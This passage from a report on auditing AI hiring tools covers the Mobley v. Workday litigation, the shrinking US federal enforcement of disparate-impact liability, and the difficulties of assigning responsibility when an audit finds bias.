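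Regulators can order changes, but they have rarely acted on bias in AI hiring tools. New York City has barely enforced its audit law. According to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), the federal EEOC had never sued an employer over its use of AI, even before the agency's policy changed in 2025. It had, however, filed a brief supporting a private lawsuit, Mobley v. Workday.

### Mobley v. Workday

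Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in February 2023. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports his allegation that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's hiring tools and was rejected every time, sometimes within hours. Other applicants have since joined the case, which now covers race, sex, age and disability. Workday denies wrongdoing and says its tools assess qualifications, not protected traits.

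The applicants object to three features. One compares a CV with a job posting, another measures how well an application fits the employer's requirements, and the third suggests past applicants for new openings. No court has yet decided whether any of them is biased. The judge rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate, but allowed the claim to proceed that its features have a disparate impact, meaning that they put one group at a disadvantage despite appearing neutral.

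| Date | Development |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | The court provisionally lets other applicants over 40 join the age claim; more than 15,000 have done so |
| May 2026 | The court refuses to make Workday hand over its bias tests or its customers' applicant data |
| June 2026 | Claims under California law go ahead |
| July 2026 | The court refuses Workday an early appeal on the age claim |
| September 2026 | The applicants ask to sue on behalf of everyone in their position |
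| November 2026 | Workday opposes this and asks the court to break up the age group |
| March 2027 | Hearing on both requests, set for 9 March |

Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* lists most of the 2026 rulings. The one on bias tests matters most for auditing. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that the court held that attorney-client privilege protects the tests, because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and the purpose was legal advice. Workday had published a fact sheet stating that it tests for bias, but the court decided that this didn't oblige it to reveal the tests. A company can therefore tell customers about such tests and keep the results secret.

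Maatman and colleagues, who write for a law firm that advises employers, recommend that other companies run their bias testing under legal counsel too. This has some merit, because a company that fears its own results might otherwise not test at all. But it also means that applicants may never see the most thorough audits of hiring tools.

Missing data has weakened the age claim in particular. Workday says the applicants' expert didn't analyse age because the data contained no ages, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), which summarises the company's filings. Workday also argues there is no evidence its AI ever scored most of the 15,000 people who joined the case.

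Workday also argues that applicants describe the same outcome, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and the nearly 500 that hadn't. This is less convincing as a defence of the tools, because rejection is the normal result of a job application. According to figures the applicants cite, Workday's system handled more than 356 million applications and about 27 million job offers in 2024, or roughly 13 applications per offer. Finding out whether a feature has a disparate impact would require comparing each group's rejection rate with and without it.

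### US federal policy since 2025

Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that covers employment, allows claims of disparate impact. According to National Law Review's *Federal Enforcement of Disparate Impact Is Receding* (2026), an applicant first identifies a practice that disadvantages a group. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business. Even if the employer shows this, the applicant can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative.

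The federal government has largely stopped enforcing disparate-impact liability. An executive order of April 2025 aims to "eliminate the use of disparate-impact liability in all contexts" as far as possible, according to McGuireWoods' *DOJ Promulgates Final Rule Removing Disparate Impact Regulations Under Title VI* (2025). In September 2025 the EEOC told its staff to close every disparate-impact investigation. An Amazon delivery driver whose case it had dropped challenged the decision in court, but the judge ruled that she had no standing and could sue Amazon instead. Between December 2025 and July 2026, five departments also removed disparate-impact rules for organisations that receive federal money.

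The Justice Department went further in the June 2026 opinion that found the EEOC's guidelines unconstitutional. In its view, an employer needs to show only that a hiring practice is reasonable, is useful or serves a valid business purpose. An applicant would have to prove that the specific practice directly caused the unequal outcome, and propose an alternative that works equally well for the employer. Direct causation would be hard to prove with a tool like Workday's, which scores people before recruiters decide.

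The government argues that holding employers liable for unequal outcomes pushes them to discriminate to even out the numbers. The Justice Department says the guidelines foster "the very discrimination" they were meant to prevent, and that employers should be free to use aptitude tests and background checks even if groups score differently. Opponents see this as an attack on civil rights. Two lawyers, De Kervor and Levine, argue that the administration wants to reverse the civil rights movement's progress.

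The government's objection has some merit against audits that rely on impact ratios alone, because an employer that fears any ratio below 0.8 could equalise pass rates without checking whether the applicants were equally qualified. The objection is much weaker against a correspondence experiment, where the applicants' qualifications are identical.

The government prefers to prosecute intentional discrimination instead, but this approach suits software poorly because a model can mark down older applicants without anyone at the vendor intending it. In Mobley's case, the claim of intent failed and the disparate impact claim remains.

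None of these changes repeals Title VII. The Justice Department's opinion binds neither the courts nor private applicants, and state laws still apply, so the National Law Review article warns employers not to assume that the federal retreat lowers their risk of being sued. It adds that agencies still want employers to keep their data because the agencies may use unequal outcomes as evidence of intentional discrimination.

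However, one source of data is disappearing. Since 1966, companies with at least 100 employees have had to report the race and sex of their workforce to the EEOC every year. Olson and Savage (2026), in *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection*, report that the agency's chair, Andrea Lucas, thinks the reports may encourage employers to discriminate. Commissioner Kalpana Kotagal, the only Democrat, said that ending them would damage the agency's ability to protect workers. The commission voted 2–1 in December 2026 to end the requirement, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026). Workday, which uses its own hiring tools, had to give its reports to the applicants suing it, but future applicants may have no such reports to request.

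### Why a finding may change nothing

When an audit finds bias, each company involved can say another is responsible. Workday told Fortune (2025) that its customers "maintain full control and human oversight" of hiring. But when the applicants in the Workday case demanded data from customers, some replied that the applicants should get it from Workday. The court then refused to make Workday supply it, because the applicants hadn't shown that Workday controls the data. A hiring tool built on a language model involves another company, the model's developer. The employer can't change the model, and the developer, which can, may never learn who was hired.

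Courts have begun to narrow this gap. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that Workday may count as its customers' "agent" because they plausibly delegated to it some of the work of rejecting and advancing candidates. The judge also held that, under California law, a vendor can be directly liable for its own part in hiring, whether or not the employer is liable. Employers could narrow the gap further through contracts that, for example, require a vendor to supply the data for an audit and to repeat the audit when the underlying model changes.

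Even a company that accepts responsibility and agrees with the auditor's measurement may dispute that the gap is large enough to matter. Few people would defend a service that misjudges a third of darker-skinned women and almost no lighter-skinned men. A difference of 0.1 standard deviations in CV ratings is easier to dismiss, and the four-fifths rule is losing its official backing, which leaves no common threshold to hold a developer to. An employer can settle the question for its own tools by setting a limit on the gap before the audit, as the retail chain did.

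A fix can also create a new problem. After Gender Shades, IBM assembled a more varied collection of faces from Flickr photographs whose owners had not agreed to that use. Better gender classification didn't carry over to other tasks. A 2019 US government study of 189 face-recognition algorithms found that some were 10 to 100 times more likely to confuse two Asian or African-American people than two White people.

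The retail chain's simple remedy of deleting the departing employee's details has a similar weakness. It makes every version of a test brief identical, so the old test will find no gap no matter how the model treats older people. The chain would need new prompts that indicate age in another way, such as a manager's remark that the team is used to working with someone very experienced.
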